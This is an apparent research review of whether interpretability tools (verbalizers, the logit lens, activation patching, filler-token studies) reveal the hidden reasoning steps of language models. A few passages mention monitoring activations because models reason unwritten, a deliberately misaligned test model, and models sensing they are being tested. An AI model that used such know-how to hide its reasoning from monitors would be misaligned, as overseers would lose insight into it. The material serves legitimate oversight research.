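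Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it gave seven things: the model's answer, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning, and the mistake behind a wrong answer. From lowest to highest, the grades were absent, spurious, ambiguous, lax (a reasonably clear candidate among some noise), and strict (no noise). The graders agreed almost perfectly about the answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement. The grades for intermediate values, which an encoding count measures, are among the least reliable, with an alpha of only 0.59.

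Gemma answered 15 percent of all the problems correctly and Llama 18 percent, so the most informative results come from the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right:

| Share of descriptions that | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Single it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
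| At least hint at thinking that could have led to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resemble a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions of Qwen2.5 were nearly useless. One of the best descriptions came from Gemma, on a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. A more typical description was about 12 scouts and 3 leaders who each need 3 bottles of water. It included 15 team members and the answer 45, but also the equation "15 × 4 = 15". A search for intermediate values would count the 15 as found.

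The gap between 76 and 14 percent doesn't by itself show that the descriptions track real thinking. A verbalizer that had recovered the problem and guessed the answer would produce much the same gap, because plausible steps towards a correct answer are easier to make up than steps towards a wrong one. Among the answers that the descriptions did predict, 90 percent of the correct ones came with at least a hint of reasoning, against 46 percent of the wrong ones. The descriptions restate the problems so badly that correct intermediate values would be hard to derive from the restatements, which counts in the descriptions' favour. But the verbalizer may recover more of a problem than it writes down.

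The researchers then checked how much detail the descriptions carry. They took a problem about how many cans of soup John can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each, and varied the price. For each version, they tested whether the activation that the second copy rebuilt from the description was closer to the original than a constant guess, the average activation across all the versions. The constant guess was closer for all three models, and for Qwen2.5 it was closer even across entirely different problems. Gemma's descriptions changed with the price, Llama's changed slightly, and Qwen2.5's apparently didn't change at all. In the 24-cent version, Gemma's description gave the calculation as a dollar divided by 25 cents, which leads to the same answer, 4, but is a step from a different problem.

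The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten genuine descriptions and a new problem, without any activation, and asked it to make up a description. A single attempt usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten attempts did as well. A low reconstruction error on these problems therefore doesn't prove that a description contains anything a language model couldn't guess from the question.

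The most striking failure came from a verbalizer for Qwen3 8B that answers questions about activations and was not trained by reconstruction. Given the activations from the problem's text, it reliably wrote fluent solutions that reached the correct answer. It seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3 itself had got the problem badly wrong. A model can compute the right steps and then slip, but that probably doesn't explain why the solutions were equally good in both cases. If such a solution is as likely when the model has failed as when it has succeeded, finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gives almost no evidence about whether the model solved the problem.

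Without the activations from the problem's text, the same verbalizer sometimes solved a problem it had made up. One question asked for the smallest number of teams that 128 students could form with at most eight students per team. Qwen3 correctly answered 16, but the verbalizer described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get 4. The graders still gave this description the top mark for coherence.

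### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) would expect these failures from the way these verbalizers are trained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they argue that a description has to identify an activation for the second copy to rebuild it, but doesn't have to be right about what the activation does. Their example is a model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, and the second copy would score them equally if it recovered only Texas, even though only the first phrase gives any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

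Some evidence from other work supports the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier verbalizer whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases, although linear probes classified the same activations better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the text from their descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false claims about related matters, then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the training rewards closeness to the right activation, not truth. They also note that the rate of invented claims stayed flat during training.

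The descriptions still have some value despite this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of how Claude planned a rhyme, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse". Šekrst and Geld accept that changing words can change a reconstruction in this way, and propose making the procedure routine. If editing a claim leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that claim. Otherwise, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as expected if the claim were true.

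One problem in the July test shows why this check needs its own comparison. The question asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, the model was looking for the smallest Carmichael number (a composite that passes a common test for primes), which is 561. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and added the difference to Gemma's activation, it answered 6. This correction doesn't by itself confirm that the description had identified a hidden error, because disturbing the activation in almost any direction was often enough to correct Gemma. Across 65 promising problems, edits made for the problem itself corrected it 11 times, and edits borrowed from a random other problem corrected it 10 times.

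Researchers who use verbalizers for safety work take a more favourable view. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used verbalizers to trace this fault to malformed training data. In an automated test of investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with verbalizers did better than agents without them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic needs ways to monitor activations because its models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such methods.

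The descriptions can be useful in safety work despite their poor results on mathematics. An investigator can follow up a hint that a model suspects it is being tested, and a few invented details do little harm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than single claims, but an encoding count relies entirely on single claims about particular numbers.

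### Controls that separate reading from inventing

The simplest control is to withhold the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave verbalizers only the text that the other model had read, and on existing evaluations the activations did not seem to add anything. The verbalizers may still have used the activations, but those evaluations could not have shown whether they did. Researchers can also use this control to choose problems that the verbalizer cannot solve from the text alone. If it cannot multiply 347 by 86 when given the question, a correct product in its description of an activation is much more likely to have come from the other model.

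A related control is to verbalize a problem's components alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words in an analogy and checks whether the description names the fourth. It also verbalizes the third word by itself and recalculates the success rate using only the analogies where those descriptions never mention the fourth word. For Carmen's problem, the equivalent would be a text that mentions 10 minutes and 3 crosswords but gives no reason to multiply them. If descriptions of that text mention 30 as often as descriptions of the real problem do, then a mention of 30 isn't evidence that the model worked on the problem.

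Some tests use information that is missing from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. Arithmetic steps can't be hidden this way, because they follow from the question.

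Problems that the model gets wrong can help avoid that difficulty. In the problem about Bailey's money, a verbalizer that solves the problem itself would report 100 − 40 = 60, while one that reads Coconut's activations should report the mistaken 100 + 40 = 140. A researcher could collect many such problems and count how often the description gives the model's wrong step instead of the correct one.

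Even then, a verbalizer that had recovered the answer 140 could guess the mistake that led to it, so the researcher needs to compare it with a language model that sees the question and the wrong answer but no activations. In the July test, Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the reasons for Gemma's errors both with and without the descriptions, and three judges unanimously rated 61 percent of the pairs of guesses as definitely the same. Opus had also guessed the Carmichael mistake without the description, so the activation might not have been necessary even in that convincing example.

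## Ruling out shortcuts that run alongside the steps

A count that passes all of these checks can still mislead, because the model may have computed 30 and 40 for Carmen's problem without using them to reach its answer of 70.

This is possible because the question determines both the intermediate values and the answer. They will go together whether the values lead to the answer or the question leads to each separately:

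stepwise computation: question → intermediate values → answer

common cause: intermediate values ← question → answer

Training can encourage a language model to compute values that it doesn't need. It rewards the model for predicting whatever comes next in a text, and a text about three 10-minute crosswords may well go on to mention 30 minutes.

A model can compute an intermediate value more often when it answers correctly than when it answers wrongly, even if the value has no effect on the answer. Suppose half the problems in a test are of a familiar kind and half are unfamiliar. On the familiar problems, the model computes the value 90 percent of the time and answers correctly 90 percent of the time. On the unfamiliar ones, both figures are 30 percent. Within each half, the model is equally likely to answer correctly whether or not it computes the value. A researcher who pools the problems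 will nonetheless find the value in 75 percent of the cases where the model is right and only 37.5 percent of those where it is wrong. A similar difference between problems could explain some of the gap that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found between correct and wrong answers in arithmetic.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, gave an early demonstration that networks encode properties they do not need for their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task they kept only pairs of sentences in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On one type of network the probe was right 82.8 percent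 of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which already reflected a large amount of other text. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, but whether tense had varied in training again made little difference. In another test, the networks decided whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information and did the task equally well.

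These results apply only in part to arithmetic. Tense and the letter c are already in the input, so a network encodes them just by not discarding them, whereas a model has to compute 30 from 10 and 3. A model is therefore less likely to encode a product it doesn't use than a letter it doesn't use. But a large pretrained model computes a lot from every text it processes, and much of that is irrelevant to the question a researcher is asking.

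### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In a well-studied example, a model uses the intermediate value but also has a shortcut that bypasses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The reference solution has one intermediate value, Texas, and the answer is Austin.

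They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers tested this account on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento.

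A count of encoded steps would be 1 of 1, and the replacement shows that the step matters, but Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The model activated Texas on the way to Austin, but also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

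When two routes both contribute to a model's answer, we can't usefully say that it uses one rather than the other. Suppose that the model names the city with the highest score, that the Texas step adds 4 points to Austin's score and the direct route adds 3, and that the next-best city has 2. If a researcher removes Texas, Austin still wins by 3 to 2, and the step looks unnecessary. If the researcher instead replaces Texas with California, Sacramento gets 4 points and beats Austin's 3, and the step looks decisive. The step originally supplied four of Austin's seven points. The researcher can estimate that share by measuring how far the scores move instead of whether the answer changes, at least if the contributions simply add up.

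The Dallas example doesn't show how common such mixtures are, because Lindsey and colleagues published examples where their method had worked, and it gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B, a Meta model, on a wider range of two-step questions. They used questions where the model got both separate steps and the combined answer right. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in its layers first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Even tasks with the same form could differ in this way, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling the result, or adding 100 and doubling the result.

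Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the best rank the intermediate value reached, with 1 for first place, a half for second, and so on. In 82 percent of examples the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the value was usually either prominent or nearly absent. Across tasks, its prominence explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy, so the model could evidently do well with or without a visible intermediate value. The value was least visible in tasks where adding one fixed shift to the vector for the question's subject gave a vector close to the answer's. A model that has learned such a shift doesn't need the director's name. The logit lens can also miss a value that is there, although a second readout gave similar results.

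### Two-fact questions without the associations

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested separately whether models recall a middle fact and whether they use it. With prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they found substantial evidence that models recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, but on average only moderate evidence that models then used this to find his mother. For some types of question, models did both in more than 80 percent of prompts. Larger models were better at recalling the middle fact but not at using it, so the fact could appear in activations more often as model size increases without the models relying on it more.

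Several of the same researchers then built a set of questions that are hard to answer by association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) ask, for example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The middle fact is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because it has often seen the actor's name near "United States", or because "United States" is a good guess whenever the answer is a country.

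They removed the first kind of shortcut by combining facts that people seldom write about together and dropping names that reveal the middle fact, such as the University of Washington. They then searched 4.8 billion documents and discarded every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. Of about 100,000 questions, 7,232 remained. To remove lucky guesses, they repeated each question without the name ("in the year the person was born") and excluded the question for any model that still answered correctly. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote down the middle fact. A model's score was the share it got right among the remaining questions for which it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately.

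| Middle fact | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mostly because 96 percent of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent with written reasoning, so it could combine the facts when it was able to write the first one down. These models were among the best of 2024, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do without written reasoning.

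The country questions are good evidence that a model can chain two facts without writing anything, though there are few of these questions. Scores on some types of question stayed high when Yang and colleagues extended their search for shared documents to the whole web. They could rule out shared documents even more firmly for OLMo 7B, an open model whose complete training data they could inspect in order. Among 110 questions for which it had learned both facts and was probably not guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training, although the name and the answer had never appeared together. For 12 of those 13, it had learned the separate facts first.

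The researchers also made a similar set of questions without any of these precautions, and on average models scored about three times as high on it. A researcher who used such questions to measure silent reasoning would have overestimated it about threefold. On a question like the one about Dallas, a model may use both the shortcut and the intermediate steps, so the drop doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary correct answers come from shortcuts alone. The filtered questions test whether a model can answer without the association, but a model that can may still use it when it is available.

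Yang and colleagues also looked for the middle fact in Mistral 7B's activations, using a readout that moves an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. The middle fact appeared more often in country questions than in year questions, matching the difference in scores. Pan and colleagues' survey describes this as a contrast between genuine reasoning, where the model represents the middle fact, and shortcuts, where it does not. But the comparison was between two types of question from the same filtered set, and it shows only that the middle fact's presence correlates with success. Countries may be easier both to recall and to reason with.

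### Latent vectors that the answer does not need

Researchers can test latent reasoning models more bluntly, by leaving out the vectors that are supposed to hold the steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the model answer after zero to five of the usual six vectors. They recorded how many vectors it needed before its answer settled on the one it gives with all six.

Every model needed at least some of its vectors on arithmetic, but the models rarely needed any on two collections of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In a typical ProsQA puzzle, the model is given a long list of rules about made-up categories, such as "every wumpus is a zhorpus", and has to choose which of two categories an individual belongs to. Models that wrote out their reasoning on these puzzles needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps.

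An unchanged answer is the more informative outcome of this test because it shows that the model could reach its answer without the missing vectors. A changed answer could mean that the vectors held necessary steps, but it could also mean that their absence disrupted the model because such situations were rare in training.

The puzzles had seemed to be a success for latent reasoning. Coconut on GPT-2 Small solved 98 percent of ProsQA, while a GPT-2 that had learned from questions and answers alone solved 76 percent. But Coconut had also learned from worked solutions. To separate the two influences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer in three modes: at once, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. All three modes shared the same training data. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using latent vectors instead of answering at once, in percentage points:

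| Model | Arithmetic | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CODI, Llama | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The advantage vanished on the logic puzzles, so it probably came from the training data. The arithmetic column is more surprising, because Coconut on GPT-2 Small has the vectors that most clearly hold the steps of arithmetic solutions, yet its three-mode version gained nothing from them. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning on arithmetic by 19 points in the same model.

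A model of the same kind as Coconut, trained on the same data, can evidently learn to answer equally well without the vectors, so the clear steps in Coconut's vectors are weak evidence that it needs them. This doesn't prove that the original Coconut didn't use its 30 and 40, because the three-mode version is a separate model and two modes can reach equal accuracy by different means. The early-stopping test also showed that the original needed some of its vectors.

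Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found much the same on ProsQA. Their Coconut model scored 99.0 percent with its latent vectors and 96.6 percent from the question alone. Coconut's vectors also favoured the answer from the start, whereas a model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next category at first and the answer only at the end.

This affects an earlier interpretation of the same kind of data. Coconut's developers had seen its first vector give the highest probability to one category and some probability to others, and took this as a sign that the model was exploring several paths at once. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the most probable category was the model's final answer, which it had already reached by that first vector.

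Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got the opposite result from small models that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles:

| Layers | Accuracy without latent vectors | Accuracy with them | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8% | 94.5% | +80.7 |
| 4 | 16.0% | 96.2% | +80.2 |
| 8 | 62.8% | 80.7% | +17.9 |
| 12 | 63.0% | 61.6% | −1.4 |

The two-layer model's vectors favoured the correct next category and gave some weight to its neighbours, as a search would. Part of the model's collapse without these vectors may come from the training method, which taught it to name the first category on the path after one vector, the second after two, and so on. It had therefore never practised naming the last category without vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the deeper models still scored about 63 percent without them. But if the simplified puzzles still offer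 two possible answers, 63 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The fine-tuned model differs from the other in starting point, task and training method, so comparing them can't show which of these made the difference. The comparison does show that the same architecture can depend on its latent vectors in one setting and scarcely use them in another, so a finding about one Coconut model may not hold for others.

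Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether Coconut would pick up shortcuts planted in its training data. They used Llama 3 8B and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and arranged the training set so that about 75 percent of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test set, accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30 percent to about 70 percent.

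The second test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. During training, each question came after a long passage about the correct answer, which was not identified as the answer. The resulting model scored nearly 100 percent with such a passage, 13 percent without one, and almost zero with a passage about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60 percent in all three conditions.

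The model had clearly learned to name whatever the passage was about. But any model might learn this from such data, and Zhang and colleagues report results on these tests only for Coconut. They note that reliance on the passage jumped after the first round of training, when latent vectors began to replace written steps. The later rounds also gave the model more practice with the shortcut, so the vectors may not be responsible for the increase.

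Zhang and colleagues also swapped latent vectors between different MMLU questions. Accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent, and 17.9 percent of the answers changed. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent and changed more than half of the answers. They conclude that the latent vectors are little more than placeholders. That seems right for this model on these questions, but the model had learned to use latent vectors on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, so there was little reason to expect them to hold anything useful about general knowledge.

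### Reasoning while reading the question

A model that doesn't need its latent vectors may still have reasoned. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call Coconut's method on ProsQA a shortcut because the model has the answer before it produces any latent vectors. But it could have worked through the steps while reading the puzzle. The puzzles take three to six steps and GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so successive layers could follow the chain from one category to the next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that some form of search may happen at this stage.

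The results for models of different depth fit this reading well. Pan and colleagues review several studies that found that a model's depth limits how many steps it can take silently in a single pass. A two-layer model can take few steps while it reads, so it would need the extra passes that latent vectors provide, while a deeper model could do more in advance. But the results also fit the shortcut reading, since a larger network can learn more surface patterns. The 12-layer model's 62 percent counts against it having learned a reliable chain.

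The effect of training on worked solutions, however, is weak evidence against a shortcut. Models trained on them could solve nearly all the ProsQA puzzles immediately, while the model trained only on questions and answers solved 76 percent. Written steps seem more likely to teach a model the steps than to teach it to guess. But they may also help it pick up useful surface patterns, and Coconut's higher score may partly reflect its extra passes through the training data.

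Searching the latent vectors can't distinguish between these readings. That would require searching the activations at the question's own words, layer by layer, and correcting for chance matches because the search is so wide. High counts are uncertain for the same reason. If the model had already worked out 30 while reading Carmen's question, the 30 at Latent 1 could be a copy, and the 70 could depend on the earlier 30 instead.

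### Questions that separate the routes

Researchers can weaken the common-cause explanation by choosing questions that a shortcut is unlikely to answer. They can ask factual questions whose names and answers never appear together, and arithmetic questions with numbers that no familiar problem contains. For example, if Carmen needs 17 minutes per crossword and solves 23 of them, the model is unlikely to have memorised the total time.

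The wording needs to vary as well. Pan and colleagues describe models that had learned to do arithmetic silently from problems in a fixed format. These models often treated every operation as if the order of the numbers made no difference, which is true of addition but not of subtraction. This shortcut worked on problems in the usual format, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the statements.

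Invented entities are a stronger control because no model can have memorised facts about a zhorpus, but a model could still rely on patterns in how the puzzles are built. PrOntoQA and ProsQA consist almost entirely of invented words, and the models still solved the puzzles without their latent vectors.

Another approach is to teach a model invented facts and then ask it to combine them. Yang and colleagues warn that this training can make a model hallucinate more and use its knowledge less efficiently. It may also change the reasoning method being studied. Pan and colleagues report an experiment in which models guessed from surface plausibility when the context contained distractions, but looked up the intermediate facts in sequence after further training. Testing the retrained models would have given the wrong idea of how the original models reasoned.

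Changing the numbers in a question tests whether an intermediate value depends on the right inputs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this on 460 arithmetic problems. They assembled candidate solutions from the numbers in the latent vectors, without consulting the reference solution. For each step, they then made three edited questions, each changing one number that the step relied on. For example, if Carmen takes 11 minutes for a crossword instead of 10, the 30 at Latent 1 should become 33. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a complete solution in 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three tests, and in 67 percent when each had to pass all three.

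Passing this test rules out a fixed association between the value and the story about puzzles. But the answer also changes, from 70 to 73, so a model that computed the answer separately would show the same pattern.

A more revealing edit changes the intermediate values but keeps the answer the same. If Carmen takes 20 minutes for a crossword and solves only 2 sudokus, the total is still 70, but the products are 60 and 10 instead of 30 and 40. If 30 and 40 still appeared in the activations, they would probably come from associations with the story or the answer. If 60 and 10 replaced them, the model would be computing the products from the question, though perhaps without using them.

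The model's mistakes can be evidence that it uses the steps it computes. Suppose it computes 35 instead of 40 for the sudokus and answers 65. A separate route would have no obvious reason to be wrong by exactly the same amount, so a consistent pattern of such errors would favour stepwise computation. This isn't conclusive, because a model that misread the question could carry the misreading along both routes. No choice of question can rule that out, since every route starts from the question. To rule it out, a researcher has to change the value inside the model and leave the question as it is.

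## Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

Researchers can change a value inside a model by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with an activation saved from another. For example, the model computes a first product of 30 for Carmen's question and 36 for a different problem. The researcher saves the activation that holds the 36, runs Carmen's question again, and puts the saved activation in place of the one that holds the 30. Everything after that point runs as usual. If the model adds its two products to get the total, it should now answer 36 + 40 = 76 instead of 70.

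The second problem needs some care. If it were Carmen's question with 12 minutes per crossword, its own answer would also be 76. A model that had already worked out that total could then pass it on in the same activation as the 36. A problem with nine tasks of 4 minutes and seven of 2 minutes also has a first product of 36, but its total is 50, so it separates the possible outcomes:

| Answer after the swap | Most likely explanation |
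|---|---|
| 70 | The model didn't need this activation, or had another route to the answer |
| 76 | The model added the new value to its own 40 |
| 50 | The activation carried the other problem's answer |
| Anything else, such as 58 | The swap disrupted the computation |

Counting every changed answer as a success would not distinguish the predicted answer, 76, from an unpredicted one such as 58. Damaging almost any activation the model depends on will change some answers, whatever the activation holds. If disrupted answers fell evenly on 100 plausible numbers, only 1 percent would be 76. Even a modest rate of predicted answers is therefore good evidence against mere disruption.

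### Swaps in a latent reasoning model

In December 2025, researchers ran this kind of test on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote 20 problem templates, each with two intermediate values, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The reference solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first intermediate value at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth. Both had a high probability even when the model answered wrongly.

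The researchers then replaced each of these vectors with an average over other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value, and fell notably if they had a different one. At the other positions, neither replacement affected accuracy. Both kinds of replacement used vectors from other problems, so the difference in accuracy suggests that the value itself matters at the two positions where accuracy fell.

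They also checked whether the answer changed to the predicted number. When they replaced the fifth vector with an average for a different second value, the model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did with a random vector. This held even when the average came from other templates, so the vector probably did not contain a finished answer. Still, the model did not give the predicted answer very often. The question still implied the original answer, and the researchers saw signs that the model worked out part of the solution while reading the question.

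To weaken that second route, they averaged the activations at the question's positions over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values didn't help. So the intermediate values alone are sometimes enough to produce the right answer. The templates all had the same number of steps, though, so the result may not carry over to less uniform problems.

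### Deleting latent vectors

Deleting a vector is simpler than swapping it, but it doesn't let us predict a particular new answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of the six latent vectors to zero in several Coconut and CODI models and counted how often the answer changed. On arithmetic problems, several models changed at least 10 to 20 percent of their answers, depending on the vector. On common-sense questions, the share was mostly below 10 percent. Models built on larger language models changed fewer answers.

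These rates include answers that changed from wrong to right, and a vector of zeros is unlike anything a model processes in training. Replacing the vector with an average or adding noise gave similar patterns across positions, so the use of zeros probably doesn't explain the patterns. The results show that arithmetic answers depend on some latent vectors more than others, but they don't show which contents of those vectors matter.

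Li and colleagues also measured how changing one vector affected the model's predictions at later ones. In written reasoning, the effect went mostly to the next step. In latent reasoning, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early vector to the last. A stepwise solution can also contain skips. In Carmen's, the 30 isn't used in 5 × 8 = 40 but is used in the final sum. A researcher would therefore have to compare the skips with the structure of each problem's solution before treating them as evidence against stepwise computation.

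Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared models' reliance on their latent vectors with how often the vectors showed the steps. One of their models, Pause-as-Thought, is a control that follows Coconut's training but has learned filler tokens where Coconut feeds back vectors. The logit lens found intermediate values more often in this control than in CODI. Yet removing the latent positions cost it much less accuracy on arithmetic:

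| Model, built on GPT-2 Small | Accuracy with latent positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-Thought | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The higher count coincided with the weaker dependence. Coconut's large drop may be partly due to a lack of training in answering without latent vectors, since the Coconut model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe additionally trained to answer immediately showed no drop.

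In the last row, the model did better without its latent vectors, but it did use them when it had them. Aswal and colleagues showed this by running the model on a different problem and restoring only the latent vectors from the original one, which moved its output strongly back towards the original answer. Without the vectors, the model may have gone back to writing steps in words, since its training mixed in earlier stages in which Coconut still writes some of them.

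### Computation over filler tokens

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two much larger models without latent reasoning training, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). They put meaningless filler between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or a sequence of numbers. Filler gives a model more positions to compute at, but no written reasoning to read back. It raised accuracy on all four of their tasks:

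| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | A chain of definitions with nonsense variable names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

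Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations. Filler made of dots, numbers or letters helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less and filler placed before the question didn't help. A later model, Kimi K2.5, also improved on the equations when it produced the filler itself, from 29 to 46 percent with 25 counting tokens.

Without filler, the position that produces the answer takes information directly from the question. In DeepSeek V3, up to 15.8 percent of that position's attention went to the question. With filler, the share fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, and 13 to 18 percent went to the filler positions, which had taken information from the question.

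For tungsten plus carbon, the addends are 74 and 6, and the sum is 80. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens tended to show the first addend in the first few filler positions and the second addend later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. A Jacobian lens showed all three values in the same places. In the equations, too, the intermediate values spread across the filler in the order they normally appeared across layers. Brauer and colleagues describe this as closer to the model's ordinary single pass than to a written derivation.

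When the models got two-fact addition wrong, the addends were still there, but the correct sum was usually missing. These are the shares of problems in which each value was among the two highest-ranked numbers, with ten dots as filler:

| Value | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| Their sum | 22% | 2% | 11% | 0.7% |

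A count of encoded addends would thus be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, probably because the sum takes one of the two places when the model answers correctly. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve both facts and then fail to combine them. But a model that added 74 and 6 and got 81 would also lack the correct sum, so the failure may be a mistake in adding. In the questions about capitals, the capital was harder to find when the answer was wrong (48 percent, against 58 percent when it was right, for DeepSeek V3), so some failures came at the first step.

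A more thorough search combined the readouts from all filler positions and the later half of the layers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge, guessing the hidden values from the 50 highest-ranked tokens without seeing the question. Brauer and colleagues then changed the list to find out where its success came from:

| Two-fact addition: both addends in the top two | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
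| No judge, numbers ranked directly | 35.2% | 74.1% |
| Judge, full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Judge, numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Judge, addends replaced with random numbers | 39.2% | 28.2% |

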